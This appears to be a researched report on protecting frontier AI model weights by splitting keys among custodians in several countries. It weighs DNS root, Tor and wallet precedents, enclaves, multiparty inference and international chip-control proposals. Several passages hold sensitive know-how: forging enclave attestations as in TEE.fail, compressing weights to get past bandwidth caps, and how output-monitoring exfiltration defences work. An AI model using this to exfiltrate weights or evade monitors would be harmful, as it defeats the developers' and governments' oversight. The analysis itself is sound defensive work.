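| Key to the only copy of an encrypted file | Nothing | The file |

The IACR's members could vote again, so its strict rule only delayed them by about five weeks. Prime Trust could replace its coins only by spending money that belonged to its customers. An operator that can repair the damage with a new key can set a high threshold and accept an occasional lockout. Otherwise, it needs more spare shares or a second copy of what the key protects, and either gives a thief another way in. Custodians of encrypted model weights could be in either position. If the developer still has the weights on its own servers, it can encrypt them again under a new key. If the custodians guard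 the last copy, the model is lost when too few shares remain to meet the threshold.

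## How model weights differ from signing keys

Someone who wants custodians in several countries to guard model weights could cite the DNS root, Tor and cryptocurrency wallets as evidence that it would work. The argument has three steps:

1. These systems kept a valuable secret or power safe by dividing control among custodians.
2. Guarding model weights is similar in the ways that matter.
3. So dividing control among custodians can keep model weights safe too.

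The record only partly supports the opening claim. As far as anyone knows, nobody has stolen a DNS root key. But thieves have taken billions of dollars from systems with several signers, and Tor's operators have repeatedly had to replace keys that might have leaked. Staff could also use the root key without the custodians, so it is unclear how much the custodians contributed to its security. Even if the claim were true, the conclusion would depend on how similar weights are to keys. If they differ in an important way, the precedents would not be good evidence that custodians can protect weights, though custodians might still be able to.

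### Copied weights cannot be recalled

A stolen DNS root key or Tor authority key becomes useless once users' software stops trusting it. A developer whose weights have leaked can encrypt the remaining copies under a new key, but the thief can still use the stolen copy.

Stolen cryptocurrency is a closer comparison, because usually nobody can reverse the transfer. But the owner no longer has the coins, and investigators can follow them on the ledger. A thief who copies weights leaves the original in place and can make any number of copies. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting models while they run, notes that a competitor could then adapt the model or sell access to it at negligible marginal cost. The thief would still need the hardware to run it, which is less of an obstacle for a government than for a criminal gang.

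The thief could also remove the model's safeguards and distribute the altered version widely, as *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that thieves would not face the legal, commercial and reputational pressures that encourage developers to be careful.

Time reduces the damage somewhat, since newer models will overtake the stolen one. But it will keep whatever dangerous abilities it had.

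### A theft that leaves no trace

Someone who forges a signature with a stolen key has to show it to another person, who can keep it as evidence, but a government that steals model weights can use them for years inside its own buildings. Skilled intruders can copy the file without altering the original, SecurityWeek notes, so the owner may never find out.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, there were no confirmed public cases of weight theft as of December 2025. This is weak evidence that none had happened. If the public had a one-in-ten chance of hearing about any particular theft, there would be a 73% chance that it heard about none of three thefts.

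Model weights are easier to defend than keys in one respect, because the files are much larger. A 256-bit key fits into a single short message. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes (TB). Sending that takes about four and a half hours at one gigabit per second, and six months at one megabit per second. Thiergart and colleagues therefore want hardware that caps how much data can leave the area where the weights are kept.

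A thief would compress the file first. Methods meant for normal use shrink a model up to fourfold with little loss of quality, which would cut the six months to less than seven weeks. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) explains that a thief's requirements differ from those of normal use, so the size of the file gives less protection than it seems to. Another defence is to check a model's outputs for signs that someone is using them to smuggle out the weights. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) aims to use such checks to stretch a secret theft from minutes or hours to days or years. Whoever runs the data centre would operate both defences, and custodians with shares of a key would have no part in them.

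### A few ceremonies or constant use

PTI uses the root key four times a year, so volunteers can fly in and watch. Tor's authorities vote every hour, and their software does the voting. Large exchanges sign payments every few seconds, mostly without human review. A popular AI model serves many people at once and uses its weights for each token (a word or part of a word) it produces.

A server needs the wrapping key only when it loads the model, so custodians would not have to approve every answer. But if a developer ran a model on 1,000 servers and each restarted once a week, the servers would need the key about 52,000 times a year, or six times an hour. People in several countries could not examine each request, so they would have to let software approve most of them. Whoever set that software's rules would then have more power than the custodians, as with the policy engine of a cryptocurrency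 wallet.

The weights would also be exposed for much longer than the root key, which spends almost the whole year inside a switched-off device in a safe. The weights would be in the memory of 1,000 running servers around the clock.

### A target for governments

The strongest attackers that Thiergart and colleagues consider are operations comparable to 1,000 experts working for years, with up to $1 billion and a state's infrastructure. A government that spent $1 billion attacking a 5-of-9 quorum would have $200 million for each of the five custodians it needed. It could spend the money on bribes, break-ins, or compromising a supplier that all the custodians relied on.

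No state attack on the DNS root is publicly known, perhaps because a false root signature is of limited use. The root's clean record therefore shows little about how custodians would cope with one. Cryptocurrency wallets have a much worse record, and investigators blame North Korean groups for most of the largest thefts. Those groups wanted money, but a government might want model weights even more because, according to *AI Security Priorities*, stealing them could erase years of a rival's technological lead.

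AI developers are not yet ready for government-backed hackers. RAND's scale for weight security runs from level 1, which stops amateurs, to level 5, which might stop the top operations of the most capable states. The Financial Times reported in December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or below level 3, which protects against criminal gangs and insiders (Mehta, in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*). Anthropic had acknowledged in August that its measures were not sufficient against sophisticated insiders and government-backed hackers. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* describes how researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, broke into OpenAI in September using one of Anthropic's models.

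Splitting a wrapping key would not by itself do much to protect a company whose servers hold decrypted weights. An intruder could ignore the encrypted copies and look for one of those servers.

### What a custodian can check

The volunteers at a root ceremony can compare the hash of a file with the one Verisign reads out. Tor's authorities test relays and calculate the list themselves. Someone signing for a wallet can read the amount and the address if they have a good device. All of them can still be deceived, but what they approve is short and has a fixed meaning.

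If a developer asked a weight custodian to release a key share to a new server, the custodian would want to know whether the server is running the approved program and whether that program could leak the weights. The hardware can help establish which program is running, as explained below, but someone has to read the program's source code to find out whether it is safe. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) recommends that everyone involved be able to audit the code. It also suggests a build process that always produces the same program from the same code, so that each party can compile the code and compare the result.

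Custodians would also want to know what the model can do. They can use a hash to confirm that the file is the one evaluators tested, but nobody can tell how a model will behave by reading a trillion numbers. They would have to rely on test results, often from the company that wants approval. *PAL\*M* (2026) describes a way for protected hardware to attest to the properties of a large model. Custodians could use this to confirm that a test took place as described, but they would still need another way to judge whether it was the right test.

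Even a perfect check of the model would not show how people use it. A custodian who released a key for medical research could not tell from the server's program whether someone later used the model to plan a cyberattack.

### Three things a weight custodian might hold

How much these differences matter depends on whether the custodians hold shares of a wrapping key, votes on what the developer may do, or pieces of the weights themselves.

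| | Share of a wrapping key | Vote on release or deployment | Share of the weights, used in live computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 32 bytes | A signing key, often 32 bytes | 2 TB or more |
| When it is needed | When a server loads the model | At each decision | For every token |
| What it can prevent | Decryption of a stored copy | An unapproved release, if something enforces the vote | Copying by fewer than k custodians |
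| What it cannot prevent | Copying after decryption | Secret copying | Training another model on the outputs |
| Closest precedent | The DNS root's recovery shares | Tor's vote and multisignature wallets | Threshold-signature wallets |

Storing shares of a 256-bit wrapping key with nine custodians would take 288 bytes in total, while storing Shamir shares of the weights of the trillion-parameter model described above would take 18 TB.

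### When the wrapping key stops protecting

With a split wrapping key, the encrypted weights can stay in ordinary cloud storage. To run the model, a server must receive shares from enough custodians to rebuild the key and decrypt the file. Once the file is decrypted, the custodians no longer protect that copy. An administrator who can read the server's memory can copy the weights, and the custodians cannot undo this by withdrawing their shares.

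The server has to decrypt the weights because inference (running a trained model) uses their actual values. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say methods for computing on encrypted numbers are not yet fast enough for large models.

The DNS root's Recovery Key Share Holders cannot stop staff from using the root key. But that key stays inside a hardware security module (HSM), and an ordinary AI server has no such protection for model weights.

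The developer also had the weights before anyone encrypted them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest either destroying the unencrypted copies immediately or training the model inside protected hardware from the start. With the first method, custodians would have to take the developer's word that no copy remained.

### What attested hardware adds

Attested hardware is meant to do for weights roughly what an HSM does for a key. The model runs in an enclave, like those that protect key shares at some wallet companies, so even the machine's administrator cannot read the weights. The hardware also signs a statement, called an attestation, about which program the enclave is running. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe how a single key service can use such statements to decide when to release a key. Custodians could divide the job like this:

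1. The server starts the approved program in an enclave, and the program creates a temporary key pair.
2. The hardware signs a statement containing the program's fingerprint and the temporary public key.
3. Each custodian checks the statement and encrypts a share with the temporary public key.
4. The enclave decrypts the shares, rebuilds the wrapping key and decrypts the weights in protected memory.

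Nobody outside the enclave then sees the wrapping key or the weights. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the protection covers the weights in the main processor, in the memory of the GPUs (the chips that do most of the computation) and on the links between them, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 120 studies, puts the slowdown from this protection on the previous generation of chips below 7% for most requests.

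This arrangement creates a new trust root. To check an attestation, custodians must trace its signature to a key that belongs to the hardware's manufacturer. Nvidia's GPUs and the Intel and AMD processors usually paired with them all come from American companies. Nine custodians in nine countries would therefore all rely on the same few companies. Anyone who could forge an attestation could pose as an enclave and collect a quorum of shares.

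In 2025 researchers came close to doing this with an attack called TEE.fail. They placed a device between a server's memory modules and their slots and recorded the encrypted traffic. The processor always encrypts the same data at the same address in the same way, so they could use repetitions in the traffic to work out secrets. They extracted attestation keys from machines that still counted as fully trustworthy. They could then run GPU work outside the protected area and still pass Nvidia's check.

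*TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that manufacturers would have to change the processor to fix the underlying weakness. It adds that the attacker has to install the device by hand, so a well-guarded data centre is safer. Guards are a reasonable defence against burglars, but not against the government of the country where the data centre is. Thiergart and colleagues note that AI chip manufacturers do not promise that their chips will resist physical attacks. The location of the hardware therefore matters as much for weights as it does for the DNS root.

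An attacker might be able to get the weights without defeating the hardware. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that anyone who can edit the key service's rules can give themselves access to the weights. An attacker can also exploit an old program with a known flaw until the key service stops accepting it.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes stronger, purpose-built sites aimed at level 5, with one-way data links and minimal software. It says developers could build them now with proven technology. The drawbacks are limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. Thiergart and colleagues would also keep each area with direct access to the weights inside a single facility. These are sensible defences against foreign hackers, but they put all of a running copy in one building, under one government.

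### A vote on release or deployment

Custodians could instead vote on decisions, such as whether the developer may offer a model to the public. Each custodian would sign their vote with a separate key, as Tor's authorities do. Votes would be rare enough for people to study each one and would leave a record, and the group could replace a stolen voting key. This is the closest of the three arrangements to the precedents.

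The main difference is enforcement. Tor's clients reject a list without enough signatures, and the computers that run the Bitcoin ledger reject an unauthorised payment. A developer with decrypted weights can ignore the custodians' vote. To make the vote binding, the custodians would need hardware that cannot load an unapproved model, or a government willing to punish the developer. They would also need a way to detect a secret deployment inside the company.

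A vote to publish the weights should require a higher threshold than a vote to deploy the model on the developer's own servers, because the developer can end a deployment if the custodians change their minds but cannot take back published weights.

### Running a model on shares

Custodians could avoid the problem of copying after decryption by each keeping a share of the weights and running the model together, so that no machine ever has the whole model. The machines behind a threshold-signature wallet work similarly, signing without assembling the key.

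Some of the arithmetic on split weights is easy. Suppose a weight of 7 is split between two machines as 10 and 8, which add up to 18, or 7 modulo 11. To multiply the weight by an input of 3, each machine multiplies its own part by 3 modulo 11, so the first gets 8 and the second gets 2. These add up to 10, which is also 7 × 3 modulo 11.

The machines cannot reveal that result, however, because anyone who knew the input could work out the weight from it. They have to keep every intermediate result split too. In the next layer, they multiply split weights by split results, which requires exchanging messages as in threshold ECDSA. The model also has steps such as replacing negative numbers with zero, and neither machine can determine from its own part whether a number is negative. A wallet needs a handful of these joint operations per signature, while a trillion-parameter model could need about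 a trillion multiplications per token.

Current systems are very far from doing this. Zhou and colleagues found that only two of the eight cryptographic systems in their survey had run a model with 7 billion parameters or more. One of them, PUMA, took about five minutes per token with three machines, so a 500-token answer would take about 42 hours. If time grew in proportion to parameters, a trillion-parameter model would need about 12 hours per token and eight months for the same answer. Many large models use only some of their weights for each token, so the real times could be lower. But even the 7-billion-parameter model would have to run 3,000 times faster to produce ten tokens per second.

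Progress has been modest by comparison. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) reports a system 1.24 to 1.5 times as fast as the best earlier one of its type. By default, the system treats the weights as public and hides only the user's input, which protects a hospital's private records but not a developer's secret model. It can also work with weights split between its two servers. It assumes that the servers do not collude and that both follow the protocol, a strong assumption if rival governments run them. Each run also needs fresh random material, which a dealer prepares in advance.

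More custodians would make the system slower. *Federated Inference* (2026) found that computation takes longer with each additional party, even before counting network delay. *High-Throughput and Scalable Secure Inference Protocols for Deep Learning* (2026) tested groups of 11 to 63 parties, including over a simulated long-distance connection with a 40-millisecond round trip. With that delay, if a token took 1,000 rounds of messages, the machines would spend 40 seconds per token waiting on the network. All the parties ran on 11 servers from one cloud provider, so the test measured speed but not the independence of custodians.

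The shares would also be hard to store and use. Protocols of this kind often use 64-bit numbers, which would increase each share from 2 TB to 8 TB. A custodian would need a data centre instead of a smartcard, and would have to exchange huge amounts of data with the others. Thiergart and colleagues, however, forbid direct network connections between facilities that have the weights. Their rule is for whole models, and a share on its own reveals nothing, so an exception might be justified, but someone would have to design and test it first.

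Even a fast and secure version would leave another way to copy a model's capabilities. In September 2026 American security agencies warned that Chinese AI companies were training their own models on the outputs of American ones (Townsend 2026, *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*). Custodians cannot prevent this by protecting the weights, because the model has to give its users answers.

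### Backups, retired models and release decisions

Supporters of shared custody could accept all of this and reply that backups and release decisions are still worth protecting. Each stored copy gives thieves another opportunity to steal the weights. Splitting the wrapping key takes very few resources and stops a single employee from decrypting a backup alone. A company that cannot yet resist governments can still make theft harder for other attackers.

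How much custodians reduce the risk of theft depends on where else the weights are kept. Suppose that in a given year there is a 10% chance of theft from the running servers and, independently, a 5% chance of theft from a backup. The chance that someone steals the model is then 14.5%. If custodians cut the risk for the backup to 0.1%, the total would still be 10.1%. For a model that nobody is running, the same custodians would cut the total from 5% to 0.1%.

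Shared custody of a wrapping key therefore suits a model that its developer has retired or judged too dangerous to run. Each custodian could confirm once a year that they still had their share, as the DNS root's share holders do, and no server would have the weights in memory. For risky models in use, Pattern Labs and Anthropic similarly suggest keeping the key service offline until someone needs it.

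Long storage adds a risk, because a thief can copy the encrypted file now and wait for someone to leak the key or break the cipher. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this "harvest now, decrypt later". The custodians could re-encrypt their own copy under a new key, but the old key would still decrypt the stolen copy. The file's size also stops protecting it once it has been copied, because the thief then needs only the 32-byte key.

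Votes on release have a different weakness, because governments could mistake them for protection against theft. A vote cannot stop someone who has stolen a copy of the weights from using the model, but a state that has agreed to a 5-of-9 vote may assume that nobody can use it without five approvals.

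## A custody arrangement for weights, tested against past failures

One published plan would have several governments jointly hold the key to a model's weights. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sketches an international project to build AGI, which it defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people. The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. If technically feasible, the project would encrypt the weights and give each founder a part. Decryption would require the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine, so any four could block it.

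The plan is meant to stop the United States from taking over the project once AGI has been built. The United States would have 52% of the votes and half of the data centres. Major decisions, such as deploying a model or releasing its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, so the United States could veto any of them. But it could not veto decryption, because any six of the other eight founders could decrypt the weights without it. A treaty would have to settle whether the voting rule or the decryption rule prevails.

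The leaders of every founding state would also have access to switches that shut down the data centres. According to the plan, the United States might refuse this, and each founder could instead own some of the chips and be able to destroy only those. Forethought presents the plan as a work in progress and expects many of its details to be wrong.

The plan's model is Intelsat, which a group of countries founded to own a shared network of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) argues that it is a better model than the usual comparisons, CERN and the Manhattan Project, because AGI's main uses would probably be commercial. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) cites CERN and Airbus as precedents for a partnership of "bridge powers". These organisations show that states can share costs and decisions, but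 they are less useful as precedents for custody, where the members have to keep a secret from the state that hosts it.

### Sharing control of the chips

Most other proposals concern AI chips. An early proposal, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), describes a hypothetical case in which two institutes give each other some control over how they use a new AI system. In the simplest form, the system runs only after several people enter their passwords. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry and colleagues, 2024) describes chips that start a large training run only when every party has signed the request, and compares this with the locks on nuclear weapons that several authorised people must open together. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) suggests that allied states could require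 such features in the advanced chips they make.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more detailed design, called flexHEG, that would seal each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that checks everything going in and out. This processor could encrypt a model so that only certain other devices could decrypt it, and block large training runs that several states had not approved. If someone tried to open the enclosure, the device would wipe its secrets.

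Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose requiring every member of a small group of major states or blocs to sign any change to the chips' rules. Each set of rules would expire after, say, three months, and the chips would lock unless their owners installed an update, so nobody could keep using old rules. But one member could then lock everyone's chips by refusing to sign. To prevent this, they would let a smaller number of members, such as a majority, extend the existing rules.

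This would let a majority sign stricter rules in public while secretly extending the old ones for its own data centres, much as a dishonest Tor authority could send different votes to different servers. Aarne and Petrie suggest a signing device that numbers everything it signs and will not sign two conflicting versions.

*AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* describes another proposal, Plan A, under which either China or the United States would eventually be able to halt the chips in data centres at any time.

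| What the parties control | Needed to go ahead | Enough to block |
|---|---|---|
| Decrypting weights in the Intelsat-style project | 6 of 9 founders | 4 |
| Starting a large training run | All parties | 1 |
| Changing flexHEG rules | All approving states or blocs | 1 |
| Extending existing flexHEG rules | A majority, for example | Half or more |
| Keeping chips running under Plan A | China and the United States | 1 |

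The main objections concern vetoes. Sastry and colleagues point out that requiring everyone's signature makes it harder for one party to do something reckless, but gives each party great power over technical progress. The parties would also need details of the training run that the developer might want to keep secret. Aarne and Petrie add that if every state has to approve a restriction, the state most willing to take risks decides how much risk everyone bears. A k-of-n vote avoids this, but Aarne and Petrie expect major states to demand enough votes to block a decision alone, for fear that the others would unite against them.

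Critics also object to hardware controls in general. *The threat of on-chip AI hardware controls* opposes letting one government decide what the whole world can train. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) warns that whoever runs such controls could use them to monitor legitimate research or suppress commercial rivals. It also warns that a mechanism owned by one vendor or country could recreate the dependence it was meant to reduce.

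None of this is close to use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives multiparty control of training runs the lowest of four feasibility ratings, "speculative", because no prototype exists. One open question is what should happen when a signatory does not respond. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives a more optimistic estimate that chips that run only the workloads a verifier has signed are two to five years away.

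### The nearest working examples

Nine searches of the web, research papers and news found no AI laboratory that shares custody of its weights across borders. Only three of the searches were specifically about shared custody, and none separately covered the laboratories' own security pages, so an unpublicised arrangement could exist. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind describes defences that a company can run alone, such as giving staff access only while they need it and encrypting models during use.

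The closest case is a trial by the American developer Anthropic, the UK AI Safety Institute and OpenMined, a group that builds privacy software. According to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025), OpenMined put an Anthropic model and the institute's secret biology questions into one secure enclave. The enclave hid the questions from Anthropic and the weights from the institute, and either of them could refuse any computation. After setup, the test took less than two hours.

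This was a 2-of-2 quorum across a border, but it covered only one evaluation. Anthropic supplied the model and presumably kept its own copy, so the institute had no say over any other use. The Future of Life Institute's *Hardware backed compute governance* describes a similar demonstration, in which a model's owner lets someone else run it on their own machines without direct access to the weights. Both demonstrations suggest that weights can be released into protected hardware, but neither tested whether custodians in several countries could control the release.

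### Any four of seven

Suppose a developer has retired a model that it considers too dangerous to offer to the public, but that researchers occasionally need to run. The developer encrypts the weights and destroys every other copy. It splits the wrapping key among seven organisations that have no common owner and are each in a different country. Any four of them can release the key. They send their shares only to an enclave that proves it is running an approved program. All the suitable hardware is in one data centre, in one of the seven countries.

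Any four of the seven custodians (35 possible groups) can release the key or block its release. The key can still be recovered if three shares are lost. If each government can give orders only to the custodian in its own country, four governments would have to act together to obtain the key from the custodians.

That may not be enough for states in rival blocs. Suppose three of the countries belong to one bloc, two to another and two to a third. Any two blocs have at least four custodians between them, so they could release the key against the wishes of the third. The parties could therefore require the four to include at least one custodian from each bloc.

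The dealer can build this rule into the key. With the key from the earlier examples, 7 modulo 11, the dealer draws a random number for each group, say 9, 3 and 4, and subtracts all three from the key, which leaves 2. The dealer then splits the 2 among all seven custodians under a 4-of-7 rule and gives each custodian their group's number. Any four custodians can recover the 2, but they need all three group numbers to add to it to get back to 7.

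| | Any 4 of 7 | 4 of 7, with one from each group |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest coalitions that can act | 35 | 24 |
| Fewest who can block | 4 | 2 |
| Two groups can act without the third | Yes | No |
| Chance of lockout, if each custodian is away 5% of the time | 0.02% | 0.52% |
| Chance of theft, if a thief has a 5% chance with each custodian | 0.019% | 0.013% |

The group rule cuts ordinary thieves' chances by less than a third. Its benefit is political, since every group knows that the others cannot release the key without its participation. But the rule makes lockouts about 27 times more likely, even if absences are independent, which they would not be in a diplomatic crisis. If both custodians in one group withdrew on their governments' orders, the other five could not recover the key or pass it on to successors. The parties could lodge a spare copy of each group's number with a third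 party, but whoever held the copies could help to override that group's veto.

### Eight failures

The table tests the basic 4-of-7 arrangement. "Evidence" means that something similar has happened to a working system, and "reasoning" means that the answer follows from the design alone. No one has tested any of these answers on model weights.

| Failure | Does it hold? | Precaution | Cost of the precaution | Basis |
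|---|---|---|---|---|
| A safe will not open | Yes, six shares remain | Request shares well in advance | No urgent use | Evidence (DNS root, 2020) |
| A travel ban | Yes, if custodians can send shares from home | Rehearse remote release | Custodians do not see the hardware | Evidence for the problem, reasoning for the remedy |
| Thieves breach two custodians | Yes, they need two more | Replace every share | The handover may fail | Evidence (Tor, 2010) |
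| The host state seizes the hardware | Only if the model is not loaded | Load it rarely | No continuous service | Reasoning, and laboratory attacks on chips |
| The interface shows the wrong request | No | Separate checking tools and a waiting period | Duplicate work and slower repairs | Evidence (Bybit, Drift) |
| One executive controls several nodes | Up to three nodes | Inspect ownership and logins regularly | Custodians must reveal private contracts | Evidence (Ronin, Multichain) |
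| A share is lost | Yes, up to three | Test shares every year and replace lost ones | Regular work, and old shares to destroy | Evidence (IACR, League of Entropy) |
| The hardware supplier withdraws | The key survives, but the model may have nowhere to run | Approve a second supplier | A flaw in either supplier's hardware could expose the weights | Evidence of delay (DNS root, 2023), otherwise reasoning |

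The breach has a close precedent in 2010, when intruders broke into two servers belonging to Tor, which had the same 4-of-7 rule. The greater danger was to the source code on one of those servers. The equivalent for weights is the list of approved programs. An intruder who could add a program to that list would not need to steal any shares, because the custodians would send them to that program.

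The quorum makes a false request harder to stop. Suppose each custodian has an even chance of noticing that a program would leak the weights. If the request goes to all seven and needs only four approvals, it succeeds half the time, because it can pass even if three custodians object. If a single objection could halt the release for a week while the others investigated, the request would succeed only if all seven missed the problem, a 1 in 128 chance. That figure assumes the custodians check with separate tools, unlike Bybit's signers.

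A right to raise the alarm therefore seems a better precaution than a higher quorum. It lets one obstructive custodian delay the process repeatedly, but not block it permanently. The waiting period should also apply to changes to the list of approved programs. This would slow repairs, and the custodians might have to stop releasing the key while they waited for one.

The last row of the table involves a choice between theft and lockout. Suppose that in a given year, each hardware supplier has a 1% chance of a flaw that exposes the weights and, independently, a 5% chance of withdrawing.

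| Hardware rule | Chance of exposure | Chance of lockout |
|---|---|---|
| One supplier | 1% | 5% |
| Either of two suppliers | 2% | 0.25% |
| Both suppliers together | 0.01% | 9.75% |

Aarne and Petrie describe a version of the table's bottom row for rival blocs. Each bloc would make its own security processor, all data would pass through both, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. They also suggest placing one bloc's tamper-proof enclosure inside the other's. Neither bloc would have to trust the other's processor, but either could stop the machine by withdrawing support for its own. Two American suppliers would give less protection than the table suggests, because one export-control order could remove both.

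### The country that hosts the hardware

Suppose the government of the country with the data centre wants the weights. If it openly seizes the building while no model is loaded, it gets switched-off machines and an encrypted file. It can force the custodian on its territory to hand over a share, but it still needs three more from abroad. The other custodians know about the seizure and can refuse.

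A patient government would act earlier and in secret. If an attack like TEE.fail worked on this hardware, government agents could carry it out during routine maintenance and extract the key that signs attestations. The next request would look normal, and four custodians would send their shares to what they believed was an enclave. The government could then rebuild the wrapping key and decrypt every stored copy of the weights it could find, in any country.

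| Rule | Foreign shares the host state must obtain if the machines are off | If it can forge the enclave's attestation |
|---|---|---|
| 4-of-7 | 3 | 0 |
| 4-of-7, with one from each group | 3, including both other groups | 0 |
| 6-of-9 | 5 | 0 |
| 7-of-7 | 6 | 0 |

The right-hand column stays at zero because the custodians send the shares themselves, so neither a stricter quorum nor a more diverse one helps. These results are based on reasoning, since no government is known to have done this, but TEE.fail showed that the essential step was possible on real processors.

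Moving the data centre only changes which government has this opportunity. Using several countries makes it harder for one government to switch the model off, but gives more governments a machine to tamper with. If each host had an independent 5% chance of extracting the weights, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 5% with one host, 19% with four and 37% with nine. The Intelsat-style project would spread its data centres across the founding countries, so even if its 6-of-9 quorum protected the stored weights, each host could still tamper with a machine running a copy.

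A private operator would struggle to resist its host government. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* observes that a government can monitor a powerful company on its territory and take control of it by force. *The First Orbital Sovereign AI Model* points out that a bunker under the Alps is also subject to someone's law, and that the "data embassy" Estonia set up in Luxembourg in 2017 depends on its host's goodwill. It favours putting hardware in orbit, where a satellite remains under the law of the state that registered it. That would make physical seizure much harder, but the custodians would then have to worry about the registering state. The first machine is also about the size of a paperback, far too small for a frontier model.

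Inspections help less with weights than with other AI agreements. Ansari argues that hardware for treaties needs to reveal tampering, as nuclear inspections do, rather than make it impossible. This is sensible for a limit on training, because other states can respond when they discover a violation. But once someone has copied the weights, discovering a broken seal is too late to protect them.

Testing samples of the hardware has a similar weakness. Aarne and Petrie suggest that inspectors examine one finished device in a thousand. If an attacker had tampered with 1,000 devices, the inspectors would have a 63% chance of finding at least one. But they note that a single compromised device may be enough to extract a model, and the inspectors would have only a 0.1% chance of finding that one.

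Better hardware could reduce the host's advantage. *AI Security Priorities* proposes a "secure weight module", a tamper-resistant device that would store the weights, do all the computation inside and accept only a few simple commands. Existing protected hardware depends on dozens of components, any one of which could expose the weights, and leaves key management to the manufacturer by default. By existing estimates, leading firms would need 18 months to four years to develop tamper resistance that works against the strongest states, and the complete module is probably several years from production. Even if the module worked perfectly, the host state could cut off its power.
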